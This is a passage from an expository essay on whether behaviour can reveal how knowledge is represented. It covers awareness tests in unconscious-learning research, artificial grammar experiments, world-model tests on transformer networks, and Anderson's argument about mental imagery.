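A common scale also allows a comparison that Reingold and Merikle proposed in 1988. The experimenter gives a direct and an indirect test that are otherwise identical and compares their sensitivity to the same information. Suppose d′ is 0.2 on the direct test, when people try to identify something, and 0.5 on the indirect test, when the experimenter infers it from their behaviour on another task. Conscious information should help at least as much when people are trying to use it, so the higher sensitivity on the indirect test suggests that unconscious information contributed.

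This approach has an advantage over looking for zero awareness. Perruchet notes that no test measures conscious knowledge alone. In a recognition test, for example, people may call an old display familiar because it is easier to take in, not because they remember it, so a score above chance doesn't prove conscious knowledge. In Reingold and Merikle's comparison, this kind of unconscious influence on the direct test only makes it harder to find an advantage for the indirect test. But the comparison assumes that the direct test is at least as sensitive to conscious information as the indirect one.

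### Too few people and too few questions

Awareness tests often fail to detect awareness because their samples are too small. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 analyses of awareness tests from 73 studies of contextual cueing. In 78.5% of these analyses, performance did not differ significantly from chance, and researchers usually took such results to mean that the learning was unconscious. But 21.5% of the analyses were significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance if no participant had recognised anything.

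Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that exists. In the 96 analyses where Vadillo and colleagues could calculate the size of the effect, it averaged 0.31 standard deviations. The median sample across all the analyses was 16 people, which gives a power of about 0.21 for an effect of that size, nearly the same as the proportion of significant results. Researchers would need 84 people to raise the power to 0.80. A preference among journals for positive findings is unlikely to explain the significant results, because they were more common in experiments with longer awareness tests. Flukes should be more common in experiments with shorter tests.

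Vadillo and colleagues conclude that the learning in these experiments was conscious, but their figures support only the weaker claim that some people recognised some of the displays. The figures don't show that people searched faster *because* they recognised them. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Most of the 96 results favoured the absence of awareness, though none strongly, while some strongly favoured its presence.

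Larger samples help, and so may giving participants a stronger incentive. Perruchet describes a study by Reed and Johnson in which people could not recognise a sequence they had learned in a button-pressing task. When Shanks and Johnstone repeated the procedure but paid participants for each correct answer, recognition was very good. Some of the original participants may not have been trying hard enough.

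Better statistics can also help. The usual tests must estimate how much people vary in awareness. Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, point out that if everyone is guessing between two options, the expected variation is already known, as it is for coin tosses. For K people who each answer n questions, the average proportion correct has a standard error of 0.5/√(Kn). With 20 people and 100 questions each, this is about 1.1 percentage points, so an average of 52.5% would be more than two standard errors above chance. They combined this calculation with a test that can detect awareness even when some people's below-chance scores cancel out other people's above-chance scores. They also developed a Bayesian version.

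They then reanalysed 79 reported effects from 15 papers. For 61 effects, the two new tests and three standard ones led to the same conclusion. Six groups scored above chance only on the new tests, but in three other cases two of the standard tests detected awareness and the new ones did not. The choice of test evidently matters, but it would not have changed the conclusion for most of these effects.

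### Choosing the unaware afterwards

When a group scores above chance on an awareness test, researchers sometimes analyse only the people who did not. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed that learning can appear in this "unaware" subgroup even when none of it is unconscious, so finding it there does not establish unconscious learning.

Shanks simulated 200 people and gave each a single memory strength S, with an average of 1. Both measures depended on it:

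Learning effect in milliseconds = 100S + 30e₁

Awareness score = 0.3S + e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ were independent random numbers with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without error, a person with an S of 1 would have an awareness score of 0.3, but an error of −0.5 would reduce it to −0.2 and class her as unaware. Her learning effect would still be about 100 milliseconds. In the simulation, the average learning effect was 101 milliseconds for the whole group and 64 milliseconds for those with awareness scores of zero or below.

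This is an example of regression to the mean. People who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that is imperfectly correlated with it. Their expected score on the second measure, in standard deviations from the average, is their score on the first multiplied by the correlation. The correlation in the simulation was 0.28, so people 1.3 standard deviations below average in awareness should be only about 0.36 below average in learning. If researchers measured awareness by tossing a coin, the "unaware" half should show as much learning as everyone else.

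Shanks applied this argument to a well-known study by Clark and Squire, in which people heard a sound before a puff of air to the eye and learned to blink at the sound. When the sound and the puff overlapped, people classified as unaware of the connection still learned to blink. When there was a gap between them, only aware people learned. Clark and Squire took the first result as evidence of unconscious learning. Shanks noted that awareness and blinking were almost uncorrelated when the sound and the puff overlapped, but correlated at about 0.7 when there was a gap. Regression to the mean therefore predicts that the unaware group will appear to learn when the two overlap, and much less so when there is a gap.

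As Shanks admits, this doesn't explain why the correlations differed. One possible reason is that blinking does depend less on awareness when the sound and the puff overlap. But then the evidence for this is the difference between the correlations, and the selected group adds nothing to it.

The practice has continued in research on how people learn to ignore a distracting item. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* criticises it because awareness tests in similar tasks have low reliability and many people classified as unaware probably have some conscious knowledge.

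### Is the indirect test really more sensitive?

Researchers have also claimed that people can process things better unconsciously than consciously. Ten Brinke and colleagues showed people videos of actors who lied or told the truth about a theft. The viewers couldn't tell who was lying, but in a separate task they responded faster after seeing pictures of the truthful actors. Franz and von Luxburg converted both results into measures of sensitivity and found that the response times distinguished liars from truth-tellers just as poorly as the viewers' explicit judgements.

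*Advancing research on unconscious priming* (Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues, 2022) extended this criticism to priming experiments, in which a briefly shown stimulus, the prime, affects the response to a later one. Researchers usually find that the prime clearly affects response times, while people who try to identify it perform close to chance. They then infer that response times were more sensitive to the prime than the identification responses were.

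A hypothetical example shows why this inference fails. Suppose people respond in 400 milliseconds on average when the prime matches the target and 410 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 80 across individual responses. Over thousands of trials, the 10-millisecond difference would be highly significant. But d′ is only 10/80, or 0.125. An experimenter who used single response times to guess whether the prime matched, calling fast responses matches and slow ones mismatches, would be right only 52.5% of the time. If people who are asked about the prime also answer correctly 52.5% of the time, the two tests are equally sensitive. Yet with 1,000 answers, that score would usually not differ significantly from chance.

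Meyen and colleagues reanalysed 15 influential studies, partly by estimating sensitivity from published summaries. In most cases, they found no difference in sensitivity between the direct and indirect tasks. This removes the evidence for an indirect advantage in those studies, but it does not prove that the tasks were equally sensitive, since it is also a null result. In *Missing Evidence for Implicit Recognition*, Meyen makes a similar objection to research on contextual cueing.

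### Six well-trained observers

The newest evidence comes from an experiment designed to answer many of these objections. In *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic study by Vorberg and colleagues. A small arrow appeared for 12.5 milliseconds, followed by a larger arrow that made it hard to see. Participants reported the large arrow's direction as quickly as possible in some blocks and tried to report the small arrow's direction in others. The large arrow appeared 12.5 to 75 milliseconds after the onset of the small one, or 300 milliseconds after it on some easy trials.

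Only six people took part, but each completed at least 3,360 trials of each task after thorough training. The researchers collected data until Bayes factors gave strong evidence for or against an effect at most of the intervals. In the pooled data, participants identified the small arrow's direction better than chance at every interval, whereas those in the original study had performed at chance. But three of the six were at chance at one or more intervals between 25 and 50 milliseconds and still responded faster when the arrows matched. With about 500 trials per interval, bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for their chance-level scores than it would be in a 24-question recognition test.

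The researchers also compared the two tasks directly. They counted a response to the large arrow as "correct" if it was fast and the arrows matched, or slow and the arrows did not match. For all six participants, response times scored this way revealed more about the small arrow than the participants' answers did at one or more intervals. Meyen and colleagues had looked for this indirect advantage elsewhere and not found it.

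Whether the experiment by Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues shows unconscious processing depends on whether the direct task was at least as sensitive as the indirect task to what people consciously saw. At 300 milliseconds, everyone did far better on the direct task, so they clearly understood it. But at short intervals, people may glimpse something without knowing how to use it to judge the arrow's direction. In the direct task, they also had to wait 600 milliseconds after the large arrow disappeared before answering, so they could have forgotten a brief impression. In the indirect task, they responded immediately. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about sensitivity remains disputed. Their experiment is good evidence that arrows affect what people do even when people can't identify them, but weaker evidence that those people saw nothing useful.

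Perruchet prefers to ask whether people deliberately use what they have learned, which doesn't require proof that they are unaware of it. Adults usually draw a circle clockwise if they start in its lower half and anticlockwise if they start in its upper half. Vinter and Perruchet guided people to draw the opposite way, and this changed how they drew freely afterwards. Even participants who had noticed the reversal had no obvious reason to continue it, so the change probably wasn't deliberate.

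Perruchet also observes that researchers can't apply the Information Criterion until they have correctly identified what people learned. In early work on artificial grammars, experimenters recorded that participants knew which pairs of letters were allowed, yet credited their success to unconscious knowledge of rules. If knowing the pairs was enough to succeed, there was no unconscious knowledge to explain. Testing awareness of the rules could not show whether knowing the pairs was enough.

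## The view that generalisation reveals the format of knowledge

An experimenter can tell people who know pairs of letters from people who know rules only by using strings that the two groups would sort differently. All generalisation tests rest on this idea. For instance, experimenters use cross-shaped mazes to test whether a rat has learned to go to a place or to make a particular turn.

Finding such cases takes care. In 1990, McGeorge and Burton had people do arithmetic on four-digit numbers, each containing a single 3. Afterwards people saw pairs of new numbers and had to say which number in each pair they had seen before. They picked the number with a 3 more often than chance, though they could report nothing relevant about it, and McGeorge and Burton concluded that they had learned the rule unconsciously. But numbers with a 3 also contain fewer repeated digits. If the other digits are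 random, about 31% of numbers with exactly one 3 contain a repeat, compared with 54% of numbers without a 3. Someone who avoided repeats would therefore tend to pick the numbers with a 3. The two accounts predict different choices for a pair such as 3771 and 5721. According to Perruchet, Wright and Burton showed that at least part of people's success came from rejecting repeats.

### A language of one hundred sentences

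The best-known philosophical version of the argument comes from Gareth Evans. W. V. Quine had asked what it could mean to say that a speaker follows one set of rules rather than another when both sets pick out the same sentences. In *Reply*, Evans (1981) imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, "F" means bald and "G" means happy, and so on. Any name followed by any predicate makes a sentence, so the language has 100 sentences.

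A "list speaker" might know 100 separate facts, one about what each sentence means. A "word speaker" might instead know 21 facts, 20 about what the individual words mean and one about how to combine a name with a predicate. Both understand every sentence, so no question about what a sentence means will distinguish them.

The two speakers should learn differently. Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the nine others that call someone bald. These contain every word in the language, so a word speaker should understand the remaining 81 sentences without further help, while a list speaker understands only the 19. The speakers should also lose sentences differently. If an injury destroys the word speaker's knowledge of "a", John's name, they lose all ten sentences about John. A list speaker could lose the same ten, but ten sentences lost at random would all share a word only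 about once in a trillion cases.

That figure depends on the losses being independent. If a list speaker's brain stored sentences in groups, one for each name, a single accident could remove every sentence about John and make the list speaker look like a word speaker. Losing every sentence with "F" would still take ten accidents, one for each group.

Williams, in *Davidson on reference*, shows that a speaker's ability to understand indefinitely many sentences doesn't establish that they know what the words mean. Adding two rules for building longer sentences out of shorter ones makes the ten-by-ten language infinite, but 102 principles still cover it, and 100 of them are the old list. The relevant test is whether the speaker can understand a new combination of a familiar name and a familiar predicate.

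Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit because speakers can rarely say what they know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* explains. Wright's *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (1986) summarises Evans's view that tacit knowledge consists of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that a good theory must match the causal structure of the states behind those dispositions. So Quine's question has an answer, because the word speaker has a single state that helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences about John, whereas the list speaker has ten states. Patterns of learning and loss are indirect evidence about this causal structure.

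### Rules, fragments and whole strings

Psychologists have argued about a similar choice of formats since 1967, when Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters from an artificial grammar. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, and following the arrows from the entrance to an exit spells out a string. In one widely used grammar, MVT and MTTV are grammatical and MXVT is not. Reber's participants then sorted new strings by whether they fitted the rules. They got 79% of 44 strings right, when guessing would give 50%, but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had abstracted the rules unconsciously.

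Perruchet and Pacteau proposed in 1990 that people had mostly learned which pairs of letters occur. They trained one group on whole strings and another only on the pairs that made up those strings. The second group had no chance to learn rules about longer stretches, yet the two groups' performance did not differ reliably.

A second experiment included two kinds of ungrammatical string. Some, such as MVTTV, contained only legal pairs of letters but in an illegal order. MVTTV breaks the rule that nothing may follow V–T, but its pairs (MV, VT, TT and TV) all occur in the grammatical strings MVT and MTTV. Others, such as MXVT, contained an illegal pair, in this case MX. Someone who knows the rules should reject both kinds, and someone who knows only the pairs should reject just the second. Shanks and St. John report that participants scored 22 for strings with illegal pairs and 7 for strings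 with legal pairs in an illegal order, on a scale where zero means random responding.

Servan-Schreiber and Anderson found something similar with slightly longer fragments. Their participants wrongly accepted 50% of strings that put legal fragments in an illegal order, but 26% of strings with a broken fragment. They also accepted only 70% of the grammatical strings they had already seen, so even their knowledge of the training material was incomplete.

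Brooks and Vokey argued that people also compare a new string with whole strings they remember. Someone who has studied VXVRXR might accept VXTRXR because only one letter has changed, even though it breaks the rules. When Brooks and Vokey varied similarity and grammaticality independently, each made people more likely to accept a string. Perruchet replied that similar strings and grammatical strings both share more fragments with the studied strings, which could explain both effects. However, people know more than how often each pair of letters occurred. When Dienes and colleagues showed participants the start of a string and asked which letters could come next, the participants were sensitive to the order of legal pairs even in the middle of the string.

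Shanks and St. John can use these results to give a simple explanation of why people can't report the rules: people hold instances and fragments instead. When Mathews and colleagues interrupted people's training and asked them to instruct an imaginary partner, they mostly described permitted pairs and other short sequences. Reber and Allen's participants gave reasons for 821 of 2,000 judgements, and most often mentioned pairs. These descriptions were still incomplete, since people in Mathews's study who had to rely on the instructions did worse than those who gave them. Shanks and St. John's explanation is that fragments are hard to recall without a cue.

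A puzzle task used by Reber and Lewis could make people seem to go beyond the strings they had studied. People trained on some of a grammar's strings and then rearranged letters to make the rest. The letters supplied for each puzzle allowed only certain solutions, and these necessarily contained the letter pairs that were rare in training. This could explain why the pair frequencies in people's solutions were closer to those in the whole grammar than to those in the training strings. Perruchet and colleagues found the same pattern in people who had studied only pairs.

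### New letters

A better argument for rules comes from changing the alphabet. If every M becomes C, every T becomes P and every V becomes K, then MTTV becomes CPPK. Memory for pairs of the old letters should be no help with the new ones, but knowledge of the structure should carry over. In 1969, Reber found that people who had been memorising grammatical strings made no more errors after such a change. Altmann and colleagues found that people who had studied letters could sort sequences of tones by whether they followed the same grammar, though this training raised the proportion they got right by only about 5%.

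Performance usually drops when the letters change. In Mathews's study, people trained on a single set of letters made twice as many errors after switching to another. Perruchet takes this as evidence against the idea that people learn rules, since rules should apply equally well to any letters. But even someone who had learned the rules perfectly would have to work out which new letter replaces which old one, so the drop is weaker evidence than it seems.

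The more serious objection is that other formats also predict transfer. CPPK and MTTV have the same pattern, with a double letter in the middle, so a person who remembers the whole string MTTV could accept CPPK by analogy, as Brooks and Vokey suggested. Redington and Chater showed in 1996 that simple programs that stored only fragments could match human transfer by working out during the test how the new letters corresponded to the old ones. Lotz and Kinder later found no support for analogy with whole strings, but found that people relied on repeated letters, both adjacent and further apart.

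Even infants can generalise a pattern to new sounds. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds sequences such as *gatiti* and *linana*, then new ones such as *wofefe* and *wofewo*. The infants listened longer to those like *wofewo*, which broke the pattern, although every syllable was new. They concluded that infants extract rules resembling algebra. Perruchet points out that the infants would only need to notice whether each syllable is the same as the one before, since *gatiti* and *wofefe* both go "different, same". That could also be called a rule, and it is abstract because it applies to any syllables, but it is much simpler than the grammar Reber thought his participants had learned.

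Transfer to new letters shows that people know something that doesn't depend on particular letters. Redington and Chater later argued that whether knowledge is independent of particular letters is a separate question from whether it consists of rules. Some researchers, including Knowlton and Squire, still think people learn both rules and statistics, because learning persists when the most obvious fragments no longer help. Their critics can always look for less obvious fragments that would explain this learning, and have sometimes found them. Repetitions and fragments explain most of what people do in these experiments, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

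### Greens that are too bright

People in a grammar experiment should beat chance whether they use rules, fragments or analogies, and the three accounts often differ only in how far above chance they predict people will score. A test is more informative if two formats predict opposite changes. Suppose people learn to press the left key for one shade of green and the right key for a slightly brighter one. If they learned the rule "right for brighter", they should find very bright patches easiest.

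In 1937, the psychologist Kenneth Spence worked out how learners should respond if they have only associated each shade with a response. Suppose the left key is correct at brightness step 4 and the right key at step 5. Training gives the right key a strength of 10 at step 5, 8 one step away, 4 two steps away, 1 three steps away and 0 beyond that. The left key has the same strengths around step 4. The right key's advantage is then 10 − 8 = 2 at step 5, 8 − 4 = 4 at step 6, 4 − 1 = 3 at step 7 and 1 at step 8. Learners should therefore respond best at step 6, just beyond the trained shade, and worse after that, a pattern known as peak shift.

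McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and Propositions*, found both patterns. People who could state the rule afterwards did better the further a patch was from the trained shades. Those who could not state it did best on patches a little beyond the trained shades and significantly worse on the extreme ones. Wills and Mackintosh had already found this latter pattern, called peak shift, in pigeons as well as people.

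McLaren and colleagues sorted their participants by an interview after the experiment, and people may have a rule they fail to state. But the rule "right for brighter" would not make the brightest patches harder. If the second group followed a rule, it was a different one, and McLaren and colleagues found no sign of it in what people said.

### Taxi rides and orbits

Computer scientists now run similar tests on neural networks, often to find out whether a network has a "world model", meaning some internal equivalent of the map, game board or physical law behind its training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The training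 data did not include the map itself, which has 4,580 intersections.

The usual test checks whether a network's next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues show that a program can do well on this test with no information about the board. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

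Vafa and colleagues' own tests cover more than the next move. The first, compression, requires that two routes reaching the same intersection with the same destination allow the same continuations. The second, distinction, requires that routes leading to different intersections, or with different destinations, eventually allow different ones. A perfect map would score 1 on both. All the networks almost always chose a legal next move, but those trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes scored at most 0.10 for compression and found less than a quarter of the continuations that should have distinguished two situations. A network trained on random routes was almost perfect at distinction but scored only 0.50 for compression.

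When Vafa and colleagues drew a map from this last network's routes, it contained impossible streets that crossed over others. Isolated mistakes alone don't explain these streets, since correct routes with mistakes added at the same rate produced a much better map. The networks also performed badly when given detours. When random detours replaced a tenth of the moves, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 8%.

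In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) then tested how networks learn something new, which is closer to Evans's test. They gave a trained network a small amount of data for a new task and looked at how it predicted the rest. They call this an inductive bias probe, though it does not decode anything from the network's activations.

One network had learned to predict the positions of planets from ten million simulated sequences. It accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems it had not met. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

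F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the others poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and had a computer search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all.

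Some networks in the same study had learned to play legal moves in Othello, a board game. After further training to report the whole board, they often made mistakes, but the boards they reported allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. Like people who remember pairs of letters, the networks seemed to have kept roughly what their original task required.

### What a failure leaves open

A network that fails such a test may simply have learned too little. Training on shortest routes did little to teach the networks about streets those routes avoid. The random routes were more varied, but there were also far more of them (91 million, compared with 2.9 million shortest routes), so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The training task also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks that also learned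 to predict their own next internal state produced a more coherent map of Manhattan and handled detours better. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves at once improved compression but slightly worsened distinction.

The test itself may be flawed. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random routes. They could reliably decode 99.6% of the intersections. When they changed the network's internal record of its position to another intersection next to the destination, the network chose the move that was correct from there in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

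The network had trouble keeping track of where it was. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the current one weakens, the pattern for another can replace it. This happened mostly on long routes that were still far from their destination, which were much more common in the tests than in the training data. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had correctly registered that both routes led to the same intersection, but it went wrong later, on the way to the destination. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, so the weak signal explains part of the failure but perhaps not all of it.

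Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the network was unreliable but wrong to infer that it had no coherent map. Their inference is better supported for the two shortest-path networks, where Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% and 17% of intersections.

They also found that the random-route network represents intersections with the same legal moves in similar ways. This resembles the Othello result, but this network also had a detailed map. The similarity even helped, because a network that confuses two such intersections can still make a legal move. So grouping situations by their legal moves is poor evidence that a network represents nothing else about them.

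The orbit network may also have failed because its knowledge was in a different format. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first noticed that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. The symbols didn't show that neighbouring bins were close together in space, so the network had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute forces.

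Liu and colleagues therefore trained networks on simplified orbits with continuous coordinates. When a network was given 100 earlier positions, a linear probe decoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical path almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, the probe decoded the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The first network resembled Kepler, who described the shape of orbits, and the second resembled Newton, who explained them by forces. The Keplerian network was better at predicting positions far ahead, so representing forces less precisely did not hurt its performance on the task it had learned.

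The force test was also harder than it looks. Vafa and colleagues compared their network with one that received the planets' masses and did recover Newton's law. Their network received only positions, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little information for estimating forces across different solar systems. That can't easily explain its errors within our own solar system, where it had some of the true forces to learn from.

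Teaching a network physics does not guarantee better predictions either. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate physical quantities while they learned to predict orbits. Learning about angular momentum improved the predictions, but networks that estimated physical quantities better did not necessarily predict motion better over long periods. Liu and colleagues showed that forces can be decoded from a network that sees only two positions. They did not repeat the transfer test, so it is unclear whether that network would use those forces when learning a new task.

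## Why behaviour may leave the format undetermined

Liu and colleagues could look inside their networks to see whether ellipses or forces were easier to decode. Psychologists debating mental images in the 1970s had little evidence except behaviour, and one of them, John Anderson, concluded that behaviour could never settle the debate.

People asked how many windows their home has often report that they picture each room and count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* separates this experience, which few people now deny, from the disputed claim that picture-like representations in the mind or brain cause it. According to picture theories, an image depicts its object, so the back of an image of a car represents the back of the car. The parts of a description need not represent parts of its object. In an example that Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) credit to Ned Block,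 "my" is part of "my car" but doesn't represent part of the car. According to description theories, an image consists of propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the hut is 3 cm north of the tree". A proposition can be true or false and doesn't depend on particular wording.

### Scanning an imaginary island

Kosslyn and two collaborators had people learn to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it. The 21 distances between pairs of objects all differed by at least half a centimetre. People then pictured the map and focused on one object. When they heard the name of another object, they scanned across to it and pressed a button when they reached it. They took longer when the objects were farther apart. Another group also pictured the map, but only had to decide whether the named object was on it, and didn't have to consult the image to do so. Distance made no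 difference to how long this group took.

When experimenters varied the distance and the number of letters in between separately, increasing either one made scanning take longer. In an earlier experiment, people scanning longer distances also passed more items, so a description theorist could fairly suggest that they were moving through a network of linked facts, with more links between distant objects.

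In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) prefers another explanation, that people who try to imagine scanning a map may act out what they believe would happen if they were looking at a real one, and they know that looking further takes longer. He compares them to a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after long-short-long-short. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e, except after c", not from the wiring of the box. Pylyshyn proposes that images, too, differ from other thoughts in content rather than format. He admits that he doesn't really believe this is the only difference, but says that nobody has yet clearly described another.

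Richman, Mitchell and Reznick found some support for this explanation. They gave people a map with two roads of equal length, one with a sign reading "80 miles" and the other with a sign reading "20 miles". People took longer to scan the road with the higher number. People given a description of a scanning experiment also predicted that longer distances would take longer. These predictions are poor evidence, because people seem to accept almost any suggestion about such experiments. When Kosslyn and colleagues hinted to 26 people that close objects might be hard to tell apart, those people predicted 2.32 seconds for a short distance and 1.28 for a long one, the reverse of what happens. The road-sign result is stronger evidence, and it shows that beliefs can change scanning times, though not that beliefs produced the times in the original experiment.

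### Anderson's argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that experiments like these could not show whether mental images are pictures or descriptions. Behaviour cannot be predicted from a representation alone. For example, an inner map of an island would slow people's responses only if some process moved across it at a limited speed. Every experiment therefore tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, and different representations can produce the same behaviour if the processes differ in a way that compensates.

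Anderson distinguishes three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus S into a representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response R. In the simplest case,

R = D(T(E(S)))

Now suppose that a rival theory uses another format, and that a function f translates each representation in the original format into one in the new format. No two originals may share a translation, so that an inverse function, f⁻¹, can translate back. A computer must be able to calculate both functions. The rival's encoding must also produce the translation of whatever the original encoding would have produced:

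E′(S) = f(E(S))

The rival can then transform a representation x by translating it back into the original format, applying T and translating the result forward again. To respond, it translates back and applies D:

T′(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D′(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When these processes run in order, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it:

D′(T′(E′(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))) = D(T(E(S)))

The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. They also go through the same number of states, because each state in the rival theory is the translation of a state in the original. To match reaction times as well, T′ must take no longer than T, even though it may include two translations. Anderson assumes that the rival's machinery can run fast enough, and adds that we don't know enough about the brain to rule this out.

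The process that the recipe yields may be simpler than the recipe itself. Suppose a machine counts flashes, doubles the count and beeps that many times, and the number of flashes is always a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). After 8 flashes, it stores 8, then doubles it to 16. A second machine stores only the exponent, so it represents 8 as 3, because 2³ = 8. Following the recipe, it would convert 3 back to 8, double that to 16 and convert 16 to 4. But it can get the same result by adding 1 to 3.

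Anderson's example is a task that Cooper and Shepard used in 1973. People see a tilted letter, such as an R, and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. The further the letter is from upright, the longer they usually take. In the picture theory, the representation is a grid of ones and zeros that copies the letter. T repeatedly turns the grid by a small angle until the letter is upright. D then compares the filled cells with those of a stored R and answers "normal" if they match closely enough. If each step turned the grid by 5° and took 20 milliseconds, a letter tilted by 60° would need 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, and a letter tilted by 120° would need 480 milliseconds.

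In the description theory, the representation of an R is a list of propositions that give the lengths of its six lines, the angles between them, and the direction of each important point from the middle of the upright stroke. In a normal, upright R, the right-hand end of the middle bar is at 0° and the right-hand end of the top bar is at 63°. Turning a letter changes only the directions, so T′ can adjust each of them by 5° at each step, instead of drawing a grid from the propositions, turning it and describing the result, as the recipe would require. This also takes 12 steps for a tilt of 60° and 24 for a tilt of 120°. D′ then compares the final directions with the stored ones. For a mirror image, the end of the top bar would finish at 117° instead of 63°.

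Kosslyn and Pomerantz had argued that gradual change is natural for images but arbitrary for propositions. To turn a described object upside down, for example, one could just swap "left" with "right" and "above" with "below". Anderson replied that a computer can also turn a grid by 180° as easily as by 10°, so both theories need an extra assumption to explain why people turn letters gradually. A description theory could explain the island case in the same way, by storing the coordinates of each object and representing the point of attention as two numbers that change in small steps.

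The theorem applies only if the rival format preserves every distinction that the original makes. Someone who remembers only that the hut is left of the tree can't produce scanning times that vary with the distance between the two. For the same reason, the grammar experiments could separate people who knew only letter pairs from people who knew more. When two formats hold the same information, they can produce the same behaviour. Evans's list speaker, for instance, could learn as quickly as his word speaker if each lesson changed many entries on the list at once.

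### Objections to the theorem and to its importance

The algebra is correct, so critics have to dispute its conditions or what Anderson concludes from it. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, does both. He denies that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. Where he is right, the theorem doesn't apply to those theories. If an image includes the texture of a wall and the description leaves it out, no function can recover the texture from the description. Anderson could add propositions about texture, since both sides accepted that propositions can express any well-specified information. But he would then be defending a new description theory, and the experiment would have counted against the old one.

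Hayes-Roth also denies that a propositional model deserves equal credibility just because it can account for the same data. Kosslyn and colleagues complain that Anderson had merely shown how to concoct a less economical version of any theory. Both objections concern the theorem's importance, not its validity. The letter example partly answers the second, because changing a few angles is no more complicated than turning a grid.

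Kosslyn and colleagues therefore also object to the example. They ask why anyone with a description of the letter would need to turn it. In a picture, shape and orientation are inseparable, so a tilted R has to be turned upright before it can match an upright template, but a description can state the two separately. In Anderson's version, the end of the top bar is 63° anticlockwise from the end of the middle bar in a normal R, however far the letter is tilted. In a mirror image, it is 63° clockwise. A person with this description could subtract one direction from the other and tell at once whether the letter was normal or mirrored. The picture theory gives a reason for rotation, whereas Anderson added rotation to the description theory to fit people's reaction times.

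This is a good reason to prefer the picture theory of this task, but it doesn't show that the two theories predict different times. Kosslyn and colleagues also looked for a prediction on which the theories would differ. In their model, turning a larger image means moving more cells, so it should take longer, and their early data suggested that it did. Anderson's description gave no reason to expect this. He could assume that the angles of large letters change more slowly, and his theorem guarantees that some adjustment of this kind will work. But a theory becomes less believable if it needs a new adjustment after every experiment, even if the adjusted theory always makes the same predictions as its rival.

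Pylyshyn, who favoured descriptions, rejected the argument, as the picture theorists did. He published a critique in 1979 and returned to it in a talk, *Rules and Representations* (1988). Pylyshyn calls two theories weakly equivalent if they describe different mechanisms that produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Strong equivalence also requires the same internal steps. He points out that psychologists treat reaction time as evidence of how many operations a person performed, not just as another output to predict. They would prefer a theory in which the time reflects those operations to one that only calculates the correct time from an equation.

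Anderson's rival goes through a matching series of states, so it is more than an equation. But Pylyshyn's point makes the assumption about speed look harder to justify. Suppose T takes 20 milliseconds and translation takes 2 milliseconds per line in each direction. For an R with six lines, the two translations take 24 milliseconds, which is already longer than T itself. For a letter with one line, they take only 4. Without a shortcut, the rival would be too slow and would also take longer over complicated letters. If researchers could establish independently how long the basic operations take, they could use this to reject some rivals. The objection affects the theorem's extension to reaction times but not its result about responses.

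### Simplicity, efficiency and the brain

Anderson didn't think psychologists should give up. A theory with many behavioural equivalents can still make false predictions, and an experiment that refutes it also refutes all its equivalents. He also thought that considerations other than behaviour might show how many formats people have.

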